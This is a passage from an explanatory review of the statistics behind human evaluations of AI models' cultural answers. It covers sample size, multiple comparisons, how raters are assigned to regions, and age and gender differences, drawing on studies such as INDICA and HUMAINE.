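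A study the size of the Danish one would have about a 15% chance of detecting a real gap of 5 percentage points. For an 80% chance, the gap would have to be about 15 points, for example if one group accepted 31% of the answers and the other 16%. So a non-significant result in such a small study is very weak evidence that two groups judge alike.

Significant results from small studies can also exaggerate the gap. With a margin of ±10 points, only a measured gap of more than 10 points counts as significant. If the true gap is 5 points, every significant estimate in the right direction will be more than twice the true size. Brysbaert and Stevens explain that journals are more likely to publish significant results, which makes published effects in psychology look larger than they are. Cultural evaluations could overstate gaps in a similar way if researchers mention only the groups that differ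 noticeably.

More raters cannot make up for too few questions. Suppose a crossed study uses 25 questions to compare older and younger Koreans. The gap between the groups will be large on some questions, such as those about sixtieth birthdays, and small or reversed on others. If the gap typically varies by 20 points between questions, the choice of questions alone adds a margin of about ±8 points to the average gap, however many raters take part. With 100 questions, the margin falls to ±4. Brysbaert and Stevens, citing an analysis by Jacob Westfall and colleagues, note that with too few items the required number of participants can become infinite, and vice versa.

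*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that researchers often overlook variation between the items they test. A psychologist who studies memory may average each participant's scores across a list of words and then compare the averages. That analysis treats the words as the only ones of interest, although the psychologist wants to draw conclusions about words in general, and this seriously inflates the rate of false findings. Researchers make the same mistake when they average each person's verdicts on 25 questions and then make claims about Korean culture. The paper recommends a *multilevel model*, a regression that estimates separately how much verdicts vary between raters, between items and between groups.

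It also makes sense to report gaps in percentage points. Researchers often divide a difference by the standard deviation to compare studies, but averaging over more items shrinks the standard deviation. In word-recognition data that Brysbaert and Stevens analysed, a difference of about 16 milliseconds had a standardised size of 0.19 when they averaged each participant's responses over 20 words, and 0.87 when they averaged over 420. Two cultural evaluations with the same five-percentage-point gap could also have different standardised gaps because raters in one judged more items.

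### Many groups and many topics

The Danish study split its participants in three ways and its prompts into 13 categories, including "other". Comparing the groups in every category would take 39 tests. If no groups differed, about two of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false finding would be 86% if the tests were independent. They are not quite independent, because the same people appear in all three splits, but the risk remains high.

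Most of the comparisons would also be very imprecise. Food, the most popular topic, had 198 answers. Even if two groups contributed equally and all the verdicts were independent, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about ±12 points at an acceptance rate of 24%. For education, which had 14 prompts, it would be about ±26 points.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 39 comparisons, a difference needs a p-value below 0.13% to count as significant. This limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, but detecting the same gap with 80% power then takes about twice as many raters. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The analyst ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares the smallest with 1/39 of 5%, the next with 2/39 of 5%, and so on. The last result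 that passes and all those ranked before it count as findings. On average, no more than about 5% of these findings should be false. The procedure suits a first search for topics that deserve a larger study. If researchers have one main question, such as whether older and younger people differ overall, they can name it before they collect the data and keep the ordinary 5% threshold for that test.

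Combining region, age and gender makes chance findings more likely. Two categories of each give eight groups, such as men under 30 from the capital. If the 63 Danes formed eight equal groups and all judged by the same standard, the group with the highest acceptance rate would be about 11 points above the average by luck, again assuming ρ = 0.2. Anyone who finds the top group by searching the data needs to test it on new raters before treating its high rate as a fact about Danes.

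### More raters or more items

Since money for ratings is limited, researchers have to decide whether to have many people judge a few items or a few people judge many. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people can each try one meal, or twenty people can try the same fifty meals. Both plans use a thousand meals, but the second shows much more about how opinions differ on each dish.

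Several recent papers have used simulations to find the best way to divide a fixed budget between the number of items and the number of ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common ways of comparing two models. Collecting as many as 100 ratings per item on fewer items could give more reproducible results for the same budget.

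Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the best way to divide ratings between more items and more raters per item depends on what researchers measure. They fitted a simulator to real ratings, generated answers from one ideal model and one slightly worse model, and checked how many ratings it took to tell them apart. With data modelled on DICES, comparing the models' majority verdicts took 1,000 ratings and worked with a single rater per item. Comparing the full spread of opinions took only 500 ratings, but the best result came from 80 raters per item. Measuring disagreement requires many raters on the same items because one rater can't show that an item divides people.

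These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita and colleagues (2026) corrected this by repeatedly resampling real datasets in ways that kept track of who had rated what. One dataset contains social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. Keeping each batch together raised the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart from 500 to 2,500 by majority verdict, and from 500 to 1,000 by another measure. As in the Danish calculation, more ratings are needed because 20 ratings from one person provide much less information than 20 from different people.

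Some evidence favours spreading labels across items over adding more raters per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examined how well a few people's labels predict those of a whole panel, using three collections of dialogue labelled for emotion. A second additional label on the same item improved the prediction only about a third as much as the first. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading labels evenly over the items worked better than concentrating them on a few, and the advantage was significant at 14. Wide coverage mattered more in that study than it does for distinguishing two models, because the aim was to predict a panel's opinions on as many items as possible.

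None of these papers tests how best to detect a gap between groups of raters, and Pandita and colleagues leave demographic groups for future work. For that purpose, the number of different people in each group matters most. If recruitment cost nothing, the best plan would be to ask each person for a single verdict. In practice, finding a rater from North Jutland may cost much more than asking one who has already agreed to take part for another verdict. A standard formula from survey sampling balances the two costs:

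best number of verdicts per rater = √(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

Here c is the cost of recruiting one rater divided by the cost of one verdict. If recruiting a rater costs as much as 25 verdicts and ρ is 0.2, the best number of verdicts per rater is √(25 × 4) = 10. If recruitment costs four times as much, the best number doubles to 20.

A study could meet most of these requirements by recruiting 285 people in each of two groups and giving each person 16 or 17 answers chosen at random from a list of 300. Each answer would then receive about 15 verdicts from each group, enough to reveal answers that divide people within a group. Using 300 answers would also keep the choice of questions from dominating the result. This design would require more than 9,000 verdicts, and adding a third age group or a second region would require more.

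*Who and What?* (2026) acknowledges that recruiting a representative group of raters requires many people per item, which poorly funded research groups may not be able to afford. It suggests concentrating on items where people's characteristics seem to affect their ratings. This would be an efficient way to study why older and younger Koreans disagree about birthdays. But the gap on those items would be larger than the gap on ordinary questions, so researchers should not report it as the difference between the generations. The paper also found that none of the datasets it examined recorded which batch of items each rater had received. Publishing an anonymous number for each rater and each batch would take almost no effort and would let others calculate the design effect from the actual ratings.

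## Region: how cultural answers differ within one country

Researchers need to decide what effect they expect region to have, and how to assign each person to a region, before they recruit hundreds of raters from every region. In the Danish study, people from the capital accepted slightly more answers than the other participants, but nobody knows why.

### Customs, dialect and the national default

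The simplest reason for raters from different regions to disagree is that customs differ. For *IndoCulture*, Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024) hired two residents in each of eleven Indonesian provinces to write short situations with three possible endings. In one, a man marries in traditional Acehnese dress, and the reader has to know that he wears a *rencong*, a local dagger, at his waist and not a machete, which someone from Bali might well not know. The writers chose wrong endings that could be right in another part of the country. Of the 2,429 items that passed checking, 76% were specific to one province, with the share ranging from 58% in West Java to 90% in South Sulawesi. The researchers had asked for material tailored to each province, so these figures don't measure how much of Indonesian life is local.

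Dialect affects what raters think an answer means. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi Arabic, notes that the dialect has several regional varieties, including Najdi and Hijazi, and that a phrase that is literally a blessing can be a veiled threat. A Saudi from a region where people don't use the phrase might accept an answer that takes it literally. *RegioZH* (2026) tests models on everyday Chinese expressions whose meaning changes between regions. The social meaning of the same words can also vary from place to place. In *Performance in a dialectal profiling task of LLMs* (2024), models treated the non-standard Brazilian phrase *nós vai* ("we goes") as informal when they linked it to Pernambuco and as urban when they linked it to São Paulo. Human raters may make similar associations. Koto and colleagues removed much of this variation from their items by correcting regional usage to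 standard Indonesian.

Some regions' customs are also treated as the whole country's. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (2024) had six people work on its Indonesian questions: two Javanese, two Sundanese, one Betawi and one Balinese. All of them lived on Java or Bali. If such a panel described a Javanese custom as Indonesian, it would have no member from Sumatra or Papua to object.

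Models have similar defaults. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) asked models to adapt maths problems for children in India who are taught in Bengali. The models used the Bangladeshi taka in 77 of the 101 cases where they mentioned a currency. One adaptation replaced a Western song with Bangladesh's national anthem. Most Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh, and the language apparently influenced the models more than the word "India" in the instructions did.

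Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025), in *DIWALI*, found that small models favoured some parts of India when rewriting American texts for Indian readers. The dishes that Google's Gemma 2 2B chose came mainly from Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Punjab, and none came from the northeastern states. In Koto and colleagues' study, GPT-4, now long outdated, correctly answered 89% of the questions specific to Bali but only 63% of those specific to East Java. The researchers suspect that tourism has produced far more text about Bali.

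A national default can raise or lower ratings. A rater from Punjab may accept a Punjabi dish because it is familiar, while a rater from Assam may reject it because it isn't what she eats at home, or accept it because she has always seen it described as Indian food.

### Deciding where a rater comes from

The Danish researchers asked where people had grown up. Koto and colleagues hired local residents who had lived in their province for at least ten years. Other researchers require people to have spent more than half their lives in a region. Someone who has never moved is placed in the same region under all three rules, but a migrant can be placed in different regions depending on the rule, as the examples of four hypothetical Indians show.

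| Person | Where they grew up | Current home, if ten years or more | More than half of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arun, 45, moved from Kolkata to Mumbai at 20 | East | West | West |
| Divya, 30, moved from Chennai to Delhi at 18 | South | North | South |
| Meera, 25, lived in Punjab until 9, Odisha until 17 and Gujarat since | Unclear | None | None |
| Karthik, 30, born in Delhi to Tamil parents | North | North | North |

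Both childhood and ten years' residence can be poor guides to which region a person represents. Arun would represent the East by childhood, but he has commuted in Mumbai for 25 years and may no longer know what a tram ride in Kolkata costs. Researchers who go by ten years' residence would have Divya represent the North, though she may still celebrate the Tamil harvest festival, Pongal, as her parents do.

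Under the half-of-life rule, a person's region can change with age. Arun would have counted as a man from the East at 35, but he switched to the West when he turned 40, even if his habits stayed the same. Older migrants tend to represent the region they moved to and younger ones the region they left, so a comparison between regions can reflect differences in age. The rule also excludes Meera, along with many children of soldiers and civil servants.

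All three rules put Karthik in the North, though his family may follow the cooking and marriage customs of Tamil Nadu. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* handles this better by listing ethnicity separately from place of residence. It also notes that one annotator's home, Depok, is officially in West Java but is part of Greater Jakarta.

No single rule for assigning people to a region suits every question. Childhood and family probably matter most for questions about weddings and festivals, and current residence for questions about buses and prices. Researchers could ask three short questions, about where people grew up, where they live now and when they moved, and compare the rules afterwards.

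### Asking five regions of India the same questions

The most detailed comparison of regions within one country comes from INDICA, a collection of questions and answers about everyday life in India. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) built it for *Common to Whom?* to find out whether Indians share cultural commonsense, the paper's term for the everyday knowledge that people learn by living in a place.

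The study's 611 questions, written with the help of GPT-4, cover eight areas of life from the *Outline of Cultural Materials*, a classification that anthropologists use. Five people from each of five regions (North, South, East, West and Central) answered every question in their own words. They were recruited through Prolific, and all had spent more than half their lives in their region. Each question began with "In your region", so participants described local practice, not necessarily their own.

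The researchers recorded an answer for a region only if at least four of its five participants said essentially the same thing. GPT-4o first assessed every case, and two people then checked its assessments against the original responses. The researchers kept the 515 questions that had an answer from at least one region and dropped the other 96. The remaining questions had 1,630 regional answers in total.

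All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and all five answers matched on 52 of them (39.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude from this that cultural commonsense in India is mainly regional. Those 52 questions are about 10% of the 515 they kept. Agreement varied widely by subject. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which are based on all the questions kept in each subject.

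| Area of life | Questions kept | All five regions agreed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 12 | 22.6% |
| Education | 58 | 8 | 13.8% |
| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 8 | 13.6% |
| Communication | 47 | 6 | 12.8% |
| Interpersonal relations | 86 | 9 | 10.5% |
| Finance | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Food | 50 | 3 | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 2 | 1.8% |

Regions probably agree most about traffic because laws and road rules are national. On a topic with much less agreement, people in the South named *jallikattu*, in which men try to hold on to a running bull, as a harvest festival game, while people in Central India named kite flying. A chatbot that recommended either one as the Indian custom would be wrong for many Indians.

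Any two regions agreed far more often than all five did. North and Central India gave the same answer to 68.3% of the questions both answered. Even South and East India, the pair that agreed least, matched on 60.1%.

### How firm the 39% is

With only five participants per region, a custom that most people share can easily miss the four-person threshold. If 70% of a region's people would give the same answer, the chance that at least four of five participants give it is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or 53%. This has to happen in each of the five regions for all of them to reach the threshold on the same question.

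| Share of people who give the common answer | Chance that one region has an answer | Chance that all five regions have one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 53% | 4% |
| 80% | 74% | 22% |
| 90% | 92% | 65% |

So even in a country where 90% of people in every region gave the same answer to every question, about a third of the questions would have no answer from at least one of the five regions. The 10% figure is therefore a poor measure of regional difference. The five regions did not all agree on 463 questions, but 383 of these had no answer from at least one region. For only the other 80 did all five regions have answers, and those answers did not all match.

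The 39.4% figure avoids this problem by leaving out questions with a missing answer, but chance can still affect it. Suppose 70% of people in every region prefer one answer and 30% another. At least four of a region's five participants would happen to hold the minority view about 3% of the time. Among questions with five regional answers, all five would match only about 75% of the time, even though the regions are identical. With a 60–40 split, they would match 32% of the time, which is lower than the real result.

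However, chance is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. If every question split people 60–40, all five regions would have an answer to only about 1% of the questions, but they had one to 22%. The questions were also open-ended, so a minority usually had many answers to choose from and would seldom agree on one. Madhusudan and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would be to shuffle the 25 participants into five random groups, repeat the matching many times and see how often such groups agree.

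The strictness of the matching makes a bigger difference. The researchers counted two regions as agreeing only if their answers described exactly the same practice. When they asked which fabrics are auspicious for celebrations, "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers. So did "jewelry" and "bangles" as gifts for new parents, although bangles are jewellery. Festivals and traditions had to share a name, so *godh bharai* and *valaikappu*, a northern and a southern ceremony for pregnant women, did not match. This helps to explain why agreement on festivals was so low.

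GPT-4o's first assessment used a looser standard than the human reviewers did. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4o found that all five regions agreed on 75 of 106 questions (71%), and the human reviewers reduced this to 49 (46%). These totals differ from the 52 of 132 in the main text, apparently because the appendix describes a slightly different version of the data. The two reviewers never disagreed with each other, so they applied the rule consistently, but a different rule would have produced a very different result.

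The share of questions on which all regions give the most common national answer also depends on the number of regions. If each of five regions independently had an 83% chance of giving that answer, all five would do so 0.83⁵ = 39% of the time. With the same 83% chance, the figure would be 57% for three regions and 16% for ten. The agreement between pairs of regions, 60% to 68%, doesn't depend on the number of regions in this way, so it is easier to compare with results from other countries.

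Finally, five online workers represent hundreds of millions of people. South India alone includes Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, which have four main languages (Malayalam, Tamil, Kannada and Telugu) and their own festival traditions. The researchers warn that people on Prolific may be more likely than other Indians to speak English and use the internet. Participants also needed a lot of free time, because they completed 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes each, or roughly 14 to 46 hours in total.

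The same five people answered every question for their region, so one unusual participant could change hundreds of results. If all five give the common answer 80% of the time, the region has a 74% chance of reaching the threshold on a question, but this falls to 41% if one of them never gives it. East India reached the threshold on 276 questions and West India on 354. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the East is more diverse, but one participant who gave odd or hurried answers could also explain its lower number.

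INDICA is therefore good evidence that Indians in different regions describe some customs differently, especially those around food and festivals. How much they differ is much less certain. The 39.4% figure is better read as the result of one strict rule than as the proportion of Indian culture that is shared nationwide.

### Which region's answers models give

Madhusudan and colleagues also tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken them. In the first test, the researchers named a region in each question, for example "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Gemini 3 Flash then compared each model's answer with the answer from participants in that region.

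The models gave fully correct answers 13.4% to 20.9% of the time and wrong answers 10.6% to 17.8% of the time. Most answers were partly correct, mainly because the judge had to mark down any answer that added something the regional answer lacked, even if the addition was true. For example, one model correctly said that pupils stay in their classroom while teachers move around, but lost half a mark for adding that some secondary schools do it differently. Of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the researchers examined, 89 contained too much information and one contained too little. A human rater from the region might have accepted many of these answers.

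Fully correct answers were only slightly more common for North and Central India. The second test, which left the region out, showed a clearer difference. It used 79 questions to which at least three regions had given different answers, and offered those answers as options without saying where they came from. The models chose Central Indian answers 37% more often than chance and North Indian answers 21% more often. They chose answers from the South 12% less often than chance, from the East 18% less and from the West 27% less.

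The researchers report that this pattern is significant for every model, with p-values below 0.001. However, they ran each question 30 times and treated the roughly 2,370 choices per model as independent. A model that chooses kite flying in one run will probably choose it in most of the others. If a model always made the same choice on a given question, the test would have only 79 independent observations. The largest test statistic, 209 for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, would then shrink to about 7, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. The effective number of independent observations lies somewhere between 79 and 2,370.

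All eight models leaned the same way, but models tend to share preferences, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) found that six models from different companies largely agreed in their ratings of 34 regional identities, particularly on competence. That study covers stereotypes about people, not customs, but similar training data could produce similar defaults in both.

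Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the models' preference for answers from Central and North India to the large amount of Hindi text online, the way models process less common Indian languages and the influence of Bollywood. The first explanation is plausible. Bollywood is a less convincing one because, although its films are in Hindi, the industry is based in Mumbai, in the West, whose answers the models chose least. The models might also have chosen the answer that most regions share. That would favour Central India, which agrees closely with its neighbours, but it should have favoured the West as well.

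### Raters from several regions judging the same answers

INDICA records how people describe their customs, not whether they accept a model's answers. A woman from Chennai who wrote "bangles" might still accept a chatbot's suggestion of jewellery, and she might accept kite flying as an answer about India but reject it as an answer about Tamil Nadu. Disagreement in INDICA may therefore overstate how much people would disagree if researchers asked them to accept or reject a model's answers.

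Very few studies have asked people from several regions of one country to judge the same model answers. The clearest example is the DIWALI study, in which one rater each from West Bengal, Chhattisgarh, Maharashtra, Delhi and Kerala scored the same 350 texts from 0 to 5 for cultural relevance. The texts were American maths problems that seven small models had adapted for India, sometimes badly. One adaptation replaced fruit roll-ups with *parathas*, a kind of flatbread, but still had two children "unroll" them in an eating contest.

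Averaged over the seven models, the raters from Mumbai and Delhi each gave 2.30, those from Chhattisgarh and Kerala each gave 1.94, and the one from West Bengal gave 1.83. With only one rater per state, these averages can't establish whether people from the largest cities are more generous, as they were in the Danish study. The Mumbai rater's scores, for example, might reflect Maharashtra or only that person.

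The raters agreed much more about which models were good. All five scored Llama 3.1 8B highest and Llama 3.2 1B lowest, although the Mumbai rater scored Llama 3.2 3B equally low. Their scores differed most for Llama 3.2 3B, which averaged 1.26 from the Mumbai rater and 2.48 from the Delhi rater.

The instructions probably reduced regional differences in the ratings. Sahoo and colleagues told raters to judge the texts against Indian culture as a whole, not the culture of their own state. The scale also mostly measured how much of a text the model had changed. A text earned 2 points if only the names were Indian and 4 if several details were, so a rater from Kerala could give a high score to a problem with many references to Punjabi food. All five raters were also research students, so they were more alike than five people from those states would usually be.

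Research on other countries has involved local people in different ways. In Indonesia, Koto and colleagues had the two residents of each province answer each other's questions and discarded any that the second person got wrong. This removed mistakes, but also customs that vary within a province. The *RegioZH* team recruited three people for each regional variety of Chinese to write questions, and reviewers voted on which to keep. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) has 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica, but it tested only models. For *Beyond Fluency*, native Saudi speakers wrote detailed criteria for a correct answer, and human scorers checked the models' answers against those criteria. Such fixed criteria leave scorers little room to apply their own region's standards.

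Two studies tested AI models on Nigeria, but neither compared raters from different regions. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) covered the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, in two states. It included Imo because its speech is a reference point for standard Igbo, and Ebonyi because its dialect is less well represented. When models were told to answer as someone from one state or the other, their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. But each multiple-choice question had the same correct answer for both states, so the test could not measure whether models knew how the two states differ. One linguist scored all 1,415 open-ended answers, so the study could not compare raters from Imo and Ebonyi. *NaijaFacts* (2026) used an AI judge and left human annotators to future work.

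To measure regional judgements, researchers could start with the 79 INDICA questions on which at least three regions gave different answers. They could show the same model answers to many raters from every region and ask whether each answer is right for the rater's own region and whether it is acceptable as a description of India. If raters in the South rejected an answer for their own region but accepted it for India, they would be recognising a national default that they don't follow. If they rejected it for both, a model that presented it as Indian would have a problem that a panel recruited in Delhi might never notice.

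## Age and gender: what changes in the ratings

Researchers have compared thousands of raters of different ages, but no study of regions has yet had many raters from each region judge the same answers. Older and younger people ranked chatbots differently, though they ranked them by preference, not by whether the answers fitted their culture. Studies of gender are smaller, and most of the effects are small or absent.

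### Age in the HUMAINE study

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 language models. Each participant chose a subject and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they chose the better model overall or called a tie. They also compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety. The 119,890 judgements come from about 24,000 conversations, roughly one per participant, so repeated verdicts from the same person matter much less than in the Danish study.

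The researchers set recruitment targets for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. The age groups were 18–34, 35–54, and 55 or over.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Two age groups can be more than 2.8 places apart, because one may rank a model above its overall position and the other below. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second with the younger group and tenth with the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older participants. Both models are now out of date, so the size of the age gap is more useful than the rankings.

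Chance probably explains some of the changes in rank, because many models in the lower half of the table were so close that a few extra wins could lift one several places. But the groups were of broadly similar size whether the researchers divided people by age, ethnicity or politics, so chance should have changed the ranks by similar amounts in all three cases. The extra change in rank between age groups is therefore probably real.

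The share of comparisons rated as ties also rose with age, from 9.7% among participants aged 18–34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 or over. The margin of error on that difference would be about ±1.4 points even if each age group had made only 3,700 comparisons, twice the smallest number for any of the 22 groups. On communication style, the share of ties stayed between 17% and 20% at every age, but on task performance it rose from 32% to 39%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell which model is more useful. Older people may instead have asked questions that both models answered equally well.

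### How HUMAINE turns comparisons into rankings

Counting wins would not give a fair ranking, because the models faced different opponents and each participant belonged to several groups. The researchers instead used a *hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model*. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for turning paired comparisons into scores in 1952, and Roger Davidson extended it to ties in 1970. HUMAINE adds the demographic groups. The calculation has five steps:

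1. Each language model has a skill score, θ, which is the same for all participants.
2. Each language model also has an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group. The age adjustments average zero across the age groups, and likewise for ethnicity and politics, so each one shows how far a group departs from the average opinion.
3. For a given participant, u is the sum of a model's three adjustments. The advantage of model A over model B is η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on about the same scale as one.
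4. The chance that A wins is e^η/Z, the chance of a tie is ν/Z and the chance that B wins is e^−η/Z, where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν. A larger ν means more ties.
5. Finally, the researchers weight each group's adjustments by its share of the population in the census, which is known as *post-stratification*. A model's score is the number of points it would expect from playing each of the other 27 once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

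In an invented example, A's skill score is 0.3 higher than B's and ν is 0.22. Among people aged 18–34, the adjustment is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. Among those aged 55 or over, the adjustments are reversed. Ethnicity and politics have no effect. η is 0.3 + 0.4/√3 = 0.53 for the younger group and 0.3 − 0.4/√3 = 0.07 for the older one. Younger people prefer A in 68% of comparisons and B in 23%. Older people prefer A in 48% and B in 42%.

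The word "hierarchical" refers to how the researchers estimate the adjustments. They start by assuming that group differences are small, and they estimate from the data how large the differences by age, ethnicity and politics typically are. When a group has few comparisons, its adjustments stay close to zero unless the evidence is strong, which prevents a few unusual people from producing an extreme ranking.

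Two simplifying assumptions in the method affect the age results. It uses the same ν for all ages, so if older people are more willing to call a tie, the calculation can reflect this only by giving the language models closer scores for that group. It also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up, so it can't represent a preference specific to, say, young Conservatives. Petrova and colleagues checked the second assumption on the tie rates. In the United States, combinations of two characteristics differed from the sum of their separate effects by at most 2 percentage points. In the United Kingdom the largest difference was 8.5 points, but some combinations there had very few observations, in one case only 26.

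### What HUMAINE can say about culture

HUMAINE measures which of two models people prefer, so, like the advertising study, it can't show whether older people accept answers more or less often than younger people. Its participants all lived in two rich English-speaking countries. The study didn't group them by gender, which Petrova and colleagues leave to future work.

Participants chose their own subjects, most often health (12.9%), sport (8.8%) or technology (8.1%), so the age gap could partly be due to age groups choosing different subjects. The researchers had GPT-4.1 label the subject of each conversation and published their data, so others could compare the age groups' ratings on the same subject.

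All three authors work for Prolific, the recruitment company that supplied the participants. One of their main conclusions, that unrepresentative samples hide important differences between groups, is a reason to buy Prolific's services. This commercial interest is a good reason for researchers outside the company to repeat the analysis, though it doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

### The most unusual age groups are often the smallest

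*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) appears to confirm that age matters. The researchers had 3,234 people in the United Kingdom read excerpts from political debates and say which speaker was more persuasive. The 22 debaters were 13 students and nine versions of AI systems. The researchers ranked the debaters using everyone's judgements, then again for each age group. For each group, they calculated the share of the 231 possible pairs of debaters that were in the opposite order from the overall ranking.

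| Age | Raters | Pairs in the opposite order | Expected from group size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 774 | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| 31–40 | 981 | 5.6% | (reference) |
| 41–50 | 679 | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| 51–60 | 475 | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| 61–70 | 265 | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| Over 70 | 58 | 22.1% | 23.0% |

Disagreement with the overall ranking rises steadily with age, but the whole increase after 40 could be due to group size. The groups get steadily smaller from the age of 31, and smaller groups have more random error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of raters. The last column, which is not in the paper, applies this rule to the result for people aged 31–40 and comes close to the actual figure for every older group. The 58 people over 70 made only 174 judgements, so they never compared at least 57 of the 231 pairs. Robinson and colleagues write that older raters seem to apply different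 criteria, but they acknowledge the problem of small groups and recommend treating the age pattern as a hypothesis for a larger study.

Bhat and colleagues had the same difficulty with their advertising professionals. The models' scores were similar in all the age groups between 25 and 64. They differed more among people aged 18–24 and 65–74, who made only 192 and 97 comparisons.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness. These absolute ratings are closer to a measure of acceptance than a choice between two models is. Of 20 comparisons between an older age group and people aged 18–30, only one was significant. Raters aged 51–60 had 41% lower odds of giving a higher helpfulness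 rating. If half of the youngest group agreed that an answer was helpful, about 37% of those aged 51–60 would. The p-value was below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with 20 comparisons. People over 60 did not differ significantly from the youngest group, which is some evidence against a general decline in helpfulness ratings with age, but there were only 46 of them.

HUMAINE is therefore much the best evidence for an age effect, because its researchers deliberately recruited large numbers of people aged 55 or over.

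### Ageing, generation and familiarity with chatbots

An age gap in ratings can have at least three causes. Suppose older Koreans are more likely than younger ones to accept the chatbot's advice to hold a banquet for a sixtieth birthday. This could be an effect of ageing, if people come to value the banquet as their parents, and later they, approach sixty. It could be a difference between generations, if people born in the 1950s learned as children that reaching sixty was an achievement and kept that view for life, while their grandchildren never learned it. Or older people may have used chatbots less and be more impressed by one that writes good Korean.

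The cause of the gap matters to developers. If ageing explains it, the banquet will remain good advice for older users for decades. If generation explains it, the advice will gradually go out of date. If familiarity explains it, the gap is unrelated to Korean birthdays and will probably close as more older people use chatbots.

Familiarity is hard to separate from age because so few older people have used language models. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) studied 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Of the students, 84% had used a language model, compared with 12% of the older group. Participants judged two moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley and then read an argument from ChatGPT against their own judgement. In one dilemma, the older participants changed their ratings significantly more than the students did.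 Previous use of a language model did not predict who reversed their judgement, but this is weak evidence that familiarity was not the reason, because only about nine of the older participants had used one and only about nine of the students had not. Being persuaded by a chatbot is also different from rating its answers.

The age groups that use AI most don't necessarily trust it most. In *Personality over Precision* (2025), a study of people who use ChatGPT to search for information, those over 55 used it less often than younger people, especially those aged 18–30. But trust was highest among people aged 30–40.

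Researchers could account for familiarity with chatbots now by asking raters how often they use them, and by recruiting people over 65 who use one every day and people under 30 who hardly ever do. They could also show some raters the same answers as ordinary text, without mentioning a chatbot. HUMAINE's older participants were already doing paid tasks online and were probably more at ease with the technology than most people their age, so the effect of familiarity may be larger in the general population.

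Separating the effect of ageing from that of generation takes longer. Researchers would have to save a set of chatbot answers and have new raters of every age judge them years later. Suppose 20% of 30-year-olds and 60% of 50-year-olds accept the banquet answer in 2026. In 2046, the 50-year-old raters will come from the generation that was 30 in 2026. About 60% of them should accept the answer if ageing causes the difference, but only about 20% if generation does.

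Even then, the researchers have to assume that opinion in general has not shifted. A person's age is the current year minus the year of birth, so if acceptance rises by 2 points with every year of age, the results look the same as if it fell by 2 points with each later year of birth while rising by 2 points a year among everyone. Researchers cannot separate these explanations statistically without further information. For customs that surveys covered decades ago, they could look at how opinion has changed since then instead of waiting until 2046.

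### Whether women and men rate differently

Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, looked for gender differences in four older datasets of judgements about human writing. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the labels "male" and "female" among the raters up to 10,000 times and counted how often a random split produced a gap as large as the real one.

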